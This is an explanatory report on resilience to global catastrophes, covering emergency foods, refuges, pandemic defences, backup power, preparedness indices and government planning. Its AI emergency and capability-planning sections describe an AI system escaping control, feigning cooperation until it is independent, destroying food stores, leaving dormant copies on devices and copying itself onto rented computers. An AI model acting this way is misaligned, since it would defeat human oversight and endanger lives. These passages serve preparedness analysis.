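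Richards thinks that bacteria fed on natural gas are one of the best options. Manufacturers grow them in steel tanks and dry them into single-cell protein, which farmers already use as animal feed. To feed the whole US population on it, the country would need:

- about 73 million tonnes a year, from more than 700 large plants
- about 16% of its natural gas production and 6% of its electricity
- about $530 billion to build the plants, or 1.9% of a year's national income

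The United States could probably afford this, and Richards thinks its industries could make the equipment. The hard part would be finishing the plants before the stored food ran out. The table gives his estimates of how long it would take to get one plant running.

| Schedule | First plant of its kind | Plant built with experience of an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Almost 50 months | About 42 months |
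| Emergency | About 29 months | About 22 months |

If the disaster struck in December, American stocks would last longer than any of these schedules. If it struck in September, they would last 21 to 22 months, or about 26 if people could also catch more fish and make sugar from wood. That might be just enough time for experienced builders, but first-time builders would need about three more months. Building even one full-size plant in advance could therefore determine whether the country ran out of food. Richards warns, though, that some of his emergency savings are probably unrealistic for hundreds of plants at once.

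His scenario is harsher than a nuclear winter because every crop dies, but it leaves every factory standing. The countries best able to build hundreds of chemical plants are also likely targets in a nuclear war, so his calculation is better evidence that the United States could survive a disease that killed its crops than that it could survive a nuclear war. The bacteria also lack some nutrients, so people would need other foods or supplements.

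Other resilient foods have different limits:

- Existing ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could in theory turn enough wood into sugar to supply 52% of American calories for a year. Richards counts on only about three months' worth of food, because some sites would be unsuitable. Sugar could make up about a third of a diet that otherwise consisted of single-cell protein.
- Simple greenhouses in the tropics might keep crops growing under a dimmer sun. They would be much less use against a crop disease, because outside air flows through them. Greenhouses that filtered the air would need about 125% of all US electricity to feed the country.
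- Seaweed can grow in cold, dim water and needs no land or fresh water. Farmers can also expand production by replanting part of what they grow. If their stock doubled every month, to take an invented rate, 1,000 tonnes would become about a million in ten months, provided that workers could supply enough ropes and boats.
- Mushrooms would be a poor main food. The United States would have to grow almost 4,500 times as many of its usual kind, which would take nearly twice its present electricity. Oyster mushrooms can grow on logs outdoors, but they would require 10 to 20 times as much wood as the country now harvests.

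In smaller disasters, many people might starve because they couldn't afford food, even if there was enough of it. Denkenberger and colleagues consider a 10% fall in world food production, which could follow a regional nuclear war, extreme climate change or bad weather in several major farming regions at once. People could make up the difference by wasting less and feeding fewer crops to animals. But prices could rise beyond what the poorest could pay, and one estimate puts the expected deaths at 500 million. Giving the poorest people money to buy food might save more of them than a new kind of food would.

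### Refuges for a few survivors

Food reserves could keep most people alive, whereas a refuge is meant for a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone outside it. Jebari proposes an underground refuge that would be isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied.

The researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that new refuges would add little. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues summarise his argument, there are already isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in shelters, so a new refuge would prevent extinction only if all of those groups died out and the people in the refuge didn't.

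Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pandemic kills almost everyone, but there is a 95% chance that some isolated group survives and eventually repopulates the Earth. A refuge can help only in the other 5% of cases. If it works in half of them, it halves the chance of extinction, from 5% to 2.5%. But if the pandemic has only a 1% chance of happening, the refuge lowers the overall risk of extinction by just 0.025 percentage points.

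The result depends mostly on the 95%, which may be too high. A submarine crew must eventually come ashore for food, perhaps while the virus is still spreading. A remote people might escape the virus but die in a nuclear winter, because hunter-gatherers don't store much food. People in rich countries have food stores but might not know how to live off the land when those ran out. A refuge with years of food, farming tools and people trained to use them could protect against both disasters. It would add the most protection where the existing groups share a weakness, as they might in a long winter or an unforeseen disaster.

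A refuge would also have to keep working for years without outside help, and its occupants would have to judge when it was safe to leave. If the refuge failed early or the occupants misjudged when to leave, most of the benefit could be lost.

### Islands as larger refuges

A self-sufficient island country could protect millions of people, along with their farms, hospitals and universities. In the simulations of nuclear winter, Australia does better than nearly every other country. Wheat would provide almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and the cooler weather would reduce its wheat harvest only slightly or even increase it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. After the largest simulated war, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year.

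Islands are more promising than bunkers for preserving civilisation, because survivors wouldn't have to rebuild every industry from nothing. But a modern society could stop working even with a good wheat harvest. Farmers might run out of imported fuel and machine parts, and large numbers of refugees would probably arrive. The simulation of the largest war also assumes that nobody attacks Australia, even though it is an American ally.

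Distance from other countries could also protect an island from a pandemic if its government closed the border before the first infected traveller arrived. But a virus with a long incubation period might reach the island before anyone thought of closing the border.

### Defences against an unknown pathogen

Scientists need to identify a pathogen before they can design a vaccine for it, and metagenomic sequencing could help them identify it sooner. It reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample and compares the results with databases of known organisms. A doctor could send in a sample from a patient with an unexplained illness, and health agencies could test waste water or an airport's air conditioning. Ord believes that with this technology, doctors in China would have known in 2019 that they were seeing a new relative of the SARS virus, and that officials who remembered SARS would probably have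 acted quickly.

Regularly sequencing genetic material in wastewater could detect a new virus before anyone has symptoms. If cases double every three days, an alarm 12 days earlier leaves one sixteenth as many cases to contain. Sequencing doesn't contain the virus, so its value depends on the response that follows.

Air filters and germicidal light can start working before anyone detects an outbreak. They also reduce colds and flu, so the owner of an office or school has a reason to install them even without a pandemic. Ord adds that research on these defences helps people protect themselves without helping anyone make a weapon, which isn't true of some research on pathogens.

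Several partial defences can stop an outbreak that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevented half of those infections, each person would infect 1.5 others, and the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly. If masks then prevented half of the remaining infections, the number would fall to 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink. Masks would prevent fewer infections if most of the remaining ones happened at home, where people don't usually wear them.

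Protective equipment would also help essential workers keep food and power supplies running in a severe pandemic. The stockpile that 80,000 Hours suggests for them would have to last until a vaccine was ready, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year.

The low rate of COVID-19 infection on planes suggests that air filters help, but many passengers also wore masks, which may explain part of the low rate. Trials in schools and offices would better show how much the same equipment could do there. Filters and lights would do little against a pathogen that spread through food, water or insect bites.

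### Backup power and communications

Sequencing machines, air filters and single-cell protein plants all need electricity. Hospitals and telephone companies keep backup generators or batteries, but these can fail.

Suppose a hospital has two backups, and each has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each backup's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the basement where they stand. The shared cause has a 2% chance of happening, which leaves each backup with roughly an 8% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance of losing both is then:

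0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

The hospital could respond by buying a third backup or by making the first two less alike. The table compares the results.

| Arrangement | Chance that all the backups fail |
|---|---|
| Two backups, independent | 1% |
| Two backups, a fifth of failures shared | 2.6% |
| Three backups, a fifth of failures shared by all | 2.1% |
| Two backups, a tenth of failures shared | 1.8% |

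A third backup generator in the basement would make little difference because the flood would still disable all three. Adding even more there could not bring the chance of failure below 2%. Moving one of the original two upstairs would probably be cheaper and do more good.

Backup systems are especially likely to fail from a shared cause in a global catastrophe. Diesel generators all over a country need fuel deliveries, so a long power cut could stop them within days of each other. Solar panels would avoid that problem but produce less in a nuclear winter, when they might be needed most. A second mobile phone network is a poor backup if it relies on the same power grid as the first, and a radio with its own battery would be better.

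Food backups can also fail together with the systems they back up. Denkenberger and colleagues expect most industry to keep working after a disaster that blocks the sun, but not necessarily after a solar storm, which could damage electricity grids. If the grid failed, a country that relied on factory-made single-cell protein would lose its main backup along with the power that farms, mills and cold stores use. Stored grain would be safer because it keeps without electricity.

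### Food, medicine and power in an AI emergency

None of these measures was designed to stop an AI system, but Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some could help by making it less harmful to turn the AI off.

If an AI system escaped human control, governments could try to contain it by shutting down the data centres and networks it ran on, or even the power supply. But cutting the power would also stop water pumps, hospital equipment and food deliveries. Officials who knew how many people this would kill might wait too long. If people had secure supplies of food, medicine and emergency power, a shutdown would kill fewer of them, and officials would be more willing to order one in time.

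As an invented example, suppose officials believe there is a 0.3% chance that an AI system will kill all eight billion people unless it is stopped, and that cutting off power worldwide would certainly stop it. The power cut would kill 50 million people if the world had not prepared for it, and 2 million if it had. Waiting would kill 24 million on average, so cutting the power would reduce expected deaths only if the world had prepared.

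This preparation could also make false alarms more dangerous. In the example, the AI system has a 99.7% chance of being harmless, so a shutdown in the prepared world would almost certainly kill two million people for nothing. Officials would also need a reliable way to check the alarm, or smaller shutdowns they could try first.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He also mentions medical supplies and the gas that heats homes in cold regions. He says these preparations might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because its success would be less certain if people could shut it down and cope without it.

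Stored grain would be much more useful in such a shutdown than single-cell protein plants, which need gas, electricity and computers and so might have to stop. A few months of grain would outlast a shutdown of several weeks, but it would have to be close to the people who needed it, since trucks and payment systems might not be working. Extra backup power would be safer at hospitals and waterworks than at data centres, where it could do harm by keeping an AI system running.

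Reserves, refuges and backup systems could all fail against a more capable AI system. The system could find the locations of food stores in government records and destroy them, or choose a pathogen that got past the usual defences. It might also cooperate until it no longer needed anything that people could switch off. Many small, varied stores would be harder to destroy than a few large ones, but they might only delay the failure.

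Even a successful shutdown might not end the danger. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices, which would restart when the power came back. Governments might then have to keep networks off for much longer than planned, and stores meant to last weeks would run out. He also accepts that in some scenarios people could never regain control, and recommends separate security measures to make those scenarios less likely.

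The argument is therefore most convincing for an AI system that can do enormous damage but still depends on infrastructure that people control. Officials would plausibly act sooner if fewer people would die as a result, but this prediction is untested because no government has faced such an emergency.

### The measures against each hazard

The table gives each measure's main effect and the strength of the evidence for it. "Strong" means long experience or a clear physical reason, "moderate" means detailed calculations or indirect observations, and "weak" means mostly untested argument. The AI column covers only loss of control, because physical supplies wouldn't prevent a permanent dictatorship.

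| Measure | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change | AI out of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Feeds people for months, but not through a long winter (moderate) | Covers gaps if deliveries stop (weak) | Covers a small or short fall in harvests (moderate) | Makes an emergency shutdown less deadly (weak) |
| Resilient foods | Could replace lost harvests if enough factories survive (moderate) | No direct effect on human disease (strong) | Could replace part of a lost harvest (moderate) | Little help if factories have to shut down (weak) |
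| Refuges | Could save a few people from famine (weak) | Could save a few people from infection (weak) | Little extra protection (weak) | Could fail if the system looked for survivors (weak) |
| Self-sufficient islands | Australia and New Zealand could still grow much of their food (moderate) | Could keep a disease out if borders closed in time (weak) | No clear advantage (weak) | Little protection if the system could reach them (weak) |
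| Metagenomic sequencing | No direct effect (strong) | Earlier warning of a new pathogen (weak) | No direct effect (strong) | Earlier warning if the system used a pathogen (weak) |
| Cleaner air and germicidal light | No effect on famine (strong) | Fewer infections through the air (moderate) | No effect on harvests (strong) | Could slow an airborne pathogen (weak) |
| Protective equipment | No effect on famine (strong) | Helps essential workers stay at work (moderate) | No effect on harvests (strong) | Could protect workers from a pathogen (weak) |
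| Backup power and communications | Helps while fuel and equipment last (weak) | Helps if workers are absent for a short time (weak) | Keeps services running in short local power cuts (strong) | Makes a shutdown less deadly, but could keep the system running (weak) |

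## Whether stronger institutions lower several risks at once

Grain stores, air filters and shutdown plans help only if someone notices the danger in time and has the authority to use them. A government that handles one kind of emergency well might handle others well too, which would make better institutions one of the broadest protections. Nearly every government faced COVID-19 at about the same time, so the pandemic is the best test of this idea so far.

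### What a robust institution would do

A robust institution would detect threats, decide quickly, keep working under strain, coordinate with rivals and keep its funding between crises. The table gives an example of each function for each hazard.

| Function | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Tell a real attack from a false alarm | Find a new disease early | Notice harvests failing in several regions | Notice a system escaping its developers' control |
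| Decide quickly | Ration food as soon as a war ends | Start testing and border checks within days | Release food reserves after a sudden shortage | Order a shutdown before a system spreads |
| Keep working | Distribute food after cities are lost | Run hospitals while many staff are ill | Cope with floods and fires in the same month | Run essential services without computer networks |
| Coordinate with rivals | Limit weapons and keep hotlines open | Share samples and data | Agree on emissions cuts | Agree on limits for dangerous systems |
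| Keep funding | Retain arms control experts | Maintain laboratories and stockpiles | Continue the same policy for decades | Retain people who can test new systems |

Speed is most valuable in a pandemic, because cases can grow exponentially. But a president who sees missiles on a warning screen may do best to wait, because the alarm could be false. For climate change, a moderate policy that lasts 30 years will probably achieve more than an ambitious one that the next government cancels.

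Governments often leave coordination until too late. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, people built the networks they needed during the crisis instead of before it, according to research by the think tank Chatham House that Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

Funding is also hard to protect. Countries recently agreed on a new pandemic treaty, but the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) warns that money for health security could fall off the political agenda. It also notes that defence budgets are growing while health budgets are overstretched. Disease monitoring might therefore get steadier funding as part of national defence.

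### How preparedness scores compared with COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, around the time the COVID-19 pandemic began, ranked the United States first among 195 countries. It scores each country out of 100 on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the strength of its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its "risk environment", which includes the quality of government.

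The Global Health Security index did poorly in its first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, found that countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, concluded that the index also failed to predict how wealthy countries responded.

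These comparisons were made too early to settle the question. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and Britain for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

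Early studies also compared reported deaths, which depend on how well a country counts them. Some countries with weak testing counted only one or two in every hundred COVID-19 deaths, so they looked far more successful than they were. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and age was the biggest risk factor for dying of the disease.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries:

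- They started with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, for 2020 and 2021.
- They calculated how many people would have died in each country if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate.
- They divided the excess deaths by that number. A country with a ratio of 2 lost twice as many people as its age structure would predict.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. At that rate, a score 20 points higher would be associated with a ratio 0.84 lower, a large difference when the world average was 1.79.

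Their main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. However, they also reported that the relationship disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which weakens their case.

The difference comes from how each group estimates unrecorded deaths. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from IHME, whose model corrects for under-reporting partly with other information about each country. The other two sources rely more on reported deaths. If the information in IHME's model is related to good government, the model could have produced some of the correlation.

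### Why the studies still disagree

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, adjusted for age and reporting in 177 countries and still found no meaningful relationship between preparedness scores and either the number of infections or the share of infected people who died.

National income is a major reason the dispute continues. Rich countries can buy laboratories and train epidemiologists, but their people also have better housing and more jobs they can do from home. Researchers who ignore income may credit preparedness with the effects of these other advantages, but removing the whole effect of income may also remove some of the benefit of the laboratories. Several of Bollyky's colleagues later argued that tests of preparedness had to account for income properly.

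In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe a 2025 study that controlled for income and corruption. The study used scores from 2019, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places. Outside the islands, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. In a country of 50 million, that would mean about 13,000 fewer deaths.

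On islands, preparedness scores made no meaningful difference to excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, and many had kept the virus out by closing their borders. Analyzing islands together with other countries could therefore make preparedness look less useful than it was.

The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It used 59 countries with complete monthly death records, so it didn't have to rely on a model to fill large gaps. Across all the countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship was much weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone, and in most years it could have been due to chance.

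Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is useless. The early finding that it did harm probably came from poor data. A modest benefit now seems more likely than none, but nobody has fully separated it from the benefits of wealth.

### Trust and effective government

General qualities of government correlated more strongly with COVID-19 deaths than most specific preparations did. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between government effectiveness and deaths, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning. The risk environment category was also the only one that still predicted fewer deaths when they used the other two sources of death estimates.

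Bollyky and colleagues found that countries with less corruption and more trust had fewer infections. They estimated that infections worldwide might have been about 13% lower if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40% lower if every country had at least as much trust between people. Both figures assume that trust caused the difference, but people may instead trust each other more in countries that are safer for other reasons.

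The United States shows that equipment and expertise can achieve little without coordination. It had the highest preparedness score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' age-adjusted comparison did better. American states followed different policies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave conflicting advice. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that economic inequality mattered more and that it predicted deaths where preparedness scores did not. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, however, the correlation with inequality was weak.

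Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend preparedness scores as a way to find gaps. They note that testing requires a laboratory, but also someone to order the tests and persuade people to take them. They also point out that countries can hold each other to promises to build laboratories, but not to promises to have good leaders.

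These results are encouraging for other hazards in one respect. Laboratories won't help in a nuclear winter, but a government that people trust and that can carry out its decisions might ration food more successfully. But no one has a reliable way to create such a government, whereas any country with enough money can build a laboratory. COVID-19 also killed a very small share of the world's population, so it can't show whether trusted governments would keep functioning if half their staff were dead.

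### What governments have done since

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022, required federal officials to assess the largest risks, write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and test that strategy in an exercise. The Act's clearest result is the assessment of six hazards that RAND published in 2024. The assessment may help officials anticipate danger, but the strategy and exercise would do more to show who would deliver food if the usual suppliers couldn't.

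The UK government admitted in its July 2025 Resilience Action Plan that it had not been as prepared for COVID-19 as it should have been. The plan uses "resilience" broadly, to include preventing emergencies as well as recovering from them.

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) is the first annual progress report. The most substantial achievement so far is an assessment of all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, officials also had a "red team" look for weaknesses in the assessment for the first time. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office had developed a programme for outside experts to examine plans for the most significant risks (*UK Resilience Academy*, 2026). Worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks have also grown, and MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK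 resilience plan* (2026) reports that the government intends to publish a national plan to deal with them.

So far, Britain has mostly produced better ways to check its plans. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the plans would work or that the country has bought what they require.

Critics also doubt that anyone is clearly in charge. Britain gives each risk to a lead department, such as the health department for pandemics. The COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing this system for emergencies that affect the whole country, but the government kept it, as a speaker complained in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*. A pathogen designed with AI could fall to the health department, the technology department or the police, and they might lose days deciding who should lead. The government has written central plans that divide the work on each catastrophic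 risk between the Cabinet Office and the lead department, which could prevent some of this confusion.

A UK parliamentary committee examined the wider National Security Strategy and was unsure whether its commitments had enough funding or which departments were responsible for them. The Starmer government, which wrote the resilience plan, ended in 2026, according to a note on the UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan*. Other ministers will therefore decide whether to keep funding the work.

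In October 2026, the Lancet Commission proposed a different solution, in which governments create dedicated units for the threats it identified. The proposal is too recent to have results. A permanent unit could work on rare dangers that busy departments put off, but it would also be easy to cut in a year without emergencies.

### Planning by capability instead of by scenario

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for it, but then faced a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms, which planners had not anticipated. Mengesha and colleagues use this example to argue against preparing for whichever disaster looks most likely.

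Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do. Planners imagine many different emergencies, list the actions each would require, and give priority to actions that are useful in many of them. Defence planners have worked this way since the early 2000s. Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to AI in four steps:

- **Scenarios.** They consider loss of control, seizure of power, and the use of AI in biological attacks and in cyberattacks. Within each group they vary three features that have two possible values, such as whether someone intended the harm. This gives eight combinations for each group, and they look for scenarios that cover as many as possible.
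- **Capabilities.** Each one combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. Their list has 65.
- **Ratings.** For each capability in each scenario, they ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and the harm it might do to other people.
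- **Priorities.** A government then chooses a rule, such as favouring capabilities that help often and rarely do harm, or those it would need in the worst cases.

Planners can find many gaps in a government's protections without estimating probabilities. Suppose an unreleased AI system copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether it has the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off. If nobody has that power, officials have found a gap, however likely or unlikely the scenario is.

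The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. If fuller studies confirm this, governments could start on both before they agree on how dangerous AI is. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and checking whether officials already have trusted contacts at AI companies and in allied governments.

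But coordination rarely seemed enough to stop a crisis. When the team counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a failure in any one of them could make the whole response fail. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so a government that was fairly good at everything could still fail most of the time. At 99% each, the chance would be about 89%.

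The method also depends on which scenarios the planners choose. The United States based a similar list on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, so the capabilities on it suited terrorism better than other dangers. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing their combinations openly and in advance, but they admit another team would have built a different set. Most of their scenarios fit a future in which AI advances quickly.

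### Measuring how well a society could cope with AI

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework tries to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI. Its creators, Gandhi and colleagues, tried it on Australia in 2025. As Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, it uses indicators of three things. For an AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals, they might include:

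- **Vulnerability**, such as how many hospitals depend on the same software.
- **Coping capacity**, such as whether staff could treat patients on paper while engineers restored the computers.
- **Adaptive capacity**, such as laws that made hospitals use more secure systems over the following years.

Simons and colleagues adapt the framework to companies that sell AI agents, using Microsoft as an example. A company can make society more vulnerable by spreading its product into essential services, but it can also help people cope by giving them tools to detect and correct failures. They assess Microsoft from its public documents, which are better evidence of what a company promises than of what it does.

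The experience with pandemic scores is a reason for caution. A country could do well on a list of AI preparations and still respond badly because its leaders ignored the experts or the public did not follow their leaders' advice. Researchers should test the framework against real incidents, starting with small ones, before governments use it to decide where to spend money.

### Rare disasters, unused skills and concentrated power

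General emergency bodies may neglect extreme risks because floods and storms take up their time. In Britain, the rules for the National Security Risk Assessment have made this worse. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. Even this relatively low estimate is above the probability threshold, but the two-year limit could still exclude the risk.

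Britain also treats AI as a source of long-term problems rather than a possible sudden emergency. Capability assessments can partly make up for this, because officials can do them without estimating a probability for every danger. But officials still have to choose which gaps to fill, and voters are more likely to complain about recent floods than about a disaster that has never happened.

Another objection is that skills decay without use. Someone who trains for a catastrophic pandemic at 30 may retire before one arrives. The usual answer is to have the same people manage smaller emergencies and take part in regular exercises. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear relationship between a country's score for exercises and its COVID-19 deaths, though the score doesn't measure how realistic the exercises were. Smaller emergencies also teach habits suited to those emergencies, so a team that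 has managed ten floods may respond too slowly to a fast-spreading epidemic.

The most serious objection to stronger institutions is that a government able to stop any catastrophe might become a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. An agency able to shut down every dangerous AI system would need the power to inspect private laboratories and switch off other people's computers. A future leader could use the same powers to silence opponents. Suppose the agency cut total existential risk from 4% to 3.6%. If it also created a 0.5% chance of permanent dictatorship, the total would rise to about 4.1%, and the agency would do more harm than good.

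Governments can reduce this danger by dividing the powers between several bodies, making emergency orders expire after a few weeks and letting courts review them. These limits may slow the response to a real emergency, but a government that people fear could be less effective anyway, since trusted governments tended to do better in the COVID-19 studies. Capability-based planning can help planners see the trade-off. One of Mengesha and colleagues' rules accepts only capabilities whose costs fall on the government itself, and they suggest that coordination does well even under that rule. The trade-off is hardest for containment, because the very worst scenarios seem to need it most.

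### Existential security as the long-term aim

Keeping humanity safe for long would take more than surviving the next crisis. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the longer-term aim existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

Even a small risk adds up if it never falls, so humanity would have to keep lowering it to have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose total existential risk starts at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 this century. If it stays at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 16%. If it halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 70%, and nearly all of the danger comes in the first few centuries.

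Existential security is a demanding standard for institutions. A treaty that prevents war for 50 years would give people valuable time, but meeting this standard would require them to keep renewing or replacing it as new technologies create dangers its drafters never considered. No government has lasted nearly long enough to show that this is possible.

Ord wants humanity to reach safety so that people can then take their time deciding what kind of future they want. A world authority that nobody could overthrow or change might prevent every war and pandemic and still take that decision away from them. The institutions would have to be durable enough to keep the risk falling while letting later generations correct them.

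## Whether resilience is worth its cost compared with prevention

Preparing for a catastrophe competes for money with preventing one. In 2022 Denkenberger and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between the two, using resilient foods as the preparation and AI safety research as the prevention. They chose AI safety because people who study existential risk generally ranked it first, so anything that beat it might deserve top priority. Three of the four researchers are associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which could receive some of the money they recommend spending.

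### What goes into the comparison

The comparison measures how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar saves. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of that potential. So does preventing a war that had a 2% chance of happening and would have permanently halved that potential.

The money for foods would pay for research, pilot projects and emergency plans, but not factories. It would help after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and after any sudden fall of about 10% in world food production, which a volcanic eruption might cause.

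Denkenberger and colleagues built two versions of the model. For the first, they sent a survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, asking how much of humanity's future would be lost in each disaster and how much preparation would help. Eight answered, including two of the paper's authors. For the second, a co-author, Anders Sandberg, chose the inputs. The table gives the average inputs. Its last two rows are a rough calculation that doesn't appear in the paper.

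| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future that the war would cost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation averts | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of the future that the shortfall would cost | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that preparation averts | 30% | 30% |
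| Years that the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Points saved in nuclear wars | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Points saved in food shortfalls | 2.3 | 0.006 |

In the survey version, a 0.6% yearly chance of war comes to roughly 12% over 20 years. If the war would mean losing 42% of humanity's future, the expected loss is about 5 percentage points, and preventing 30% of that loss saves 1.5 points. Adding the savings from the smaller shortfalls brings the total to 3.9 points, or about 0.2 for each year of protection, which matches the paper's yearly figure.

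More than half of the benefit in the survey version comes from preparing for the smaller shortfalls, because respondents estimated, on average, that losing a tenth of the world's food would reduce the value of humanity's future by 13%. That is a lot for a disaster that most people would survive, even though a shortage might lead to instability and then nuclear war. Sandberg's figure is about 400 times lower, so nearly all the benefit in his version comes from preparing for nuclear war.

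Both versions use the same model of AI safety, in which the risk of an AI catastrophe averages about 5.4% and some 500 researchers are working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and attracts others, so each hire eventually adds 2.3 people to the field.

On these averages, $80 million would pay for 13 careers and eventually add about 31 researchers. The first extra researchers do somewhat more good than later ones, so together they would avert about 0.26% of the AI risk, or 0.014 percentage points. The foods would save nearly 280 times as much for the same money.

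The published ratio for the survey version is only 20. Multiplying averages probably exaggerates the gap because the future size of the safety field is uncertain. If the field turned out to be tiny, each new researcher would be very valuable, and that possibility raises the average value of AI safety work.

### The published results

To allow for uncertainty, Denkenberger and colleagues ran the calculation 32,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range of plausible values. The table shows how often foods did more good per dollar than AI safety, and how many times more good they did on average. In each case, the comparison is with an extra dollar for AI safety after the field has received $3 billion.

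| Money spent on foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| First dollars | 98%, 400 times | 99%, 100 times |
| Average over the whole programme | 92%, 20 times | 97%, 10 times |
| 100 millionth dollar | 84%, 6 times | 93%, 4 times |

The preprint's abstract gives slightly higher figures. For the survey version, they are 99% for the first dollars and 86% for the 100 millionth dollar. For Sandberg's version, the figure for the 100 millionth dollar is 95% instead of 93%.

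For AI safety to beat the first dollars spent on resilient foods, three inputs had to be pessimistic at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's. Later dollars spent on foods lose their advantage much more easily. In Sandberg's version, lowering the assumed yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.1% would be enough by itself to make AI safety a better use of money than the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods.

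The percentages apply only if the model is right. Denkenberger and colleagues say their real confidence is significantly lower, because nobody can reliably predict how an action today will affect civilisation in the distant future.

The share of the future that humanity would lose in a nuclear war is particularly hard to know. The survey averages imply an expected loss from nuclear war of about 0.25 points a year, and Sandberg's imply 0.035. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century works out to only 0.001 points a year. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since the survey respondents could also count lasting harm short of an existential catastrophe, such as worse values among the survivors.

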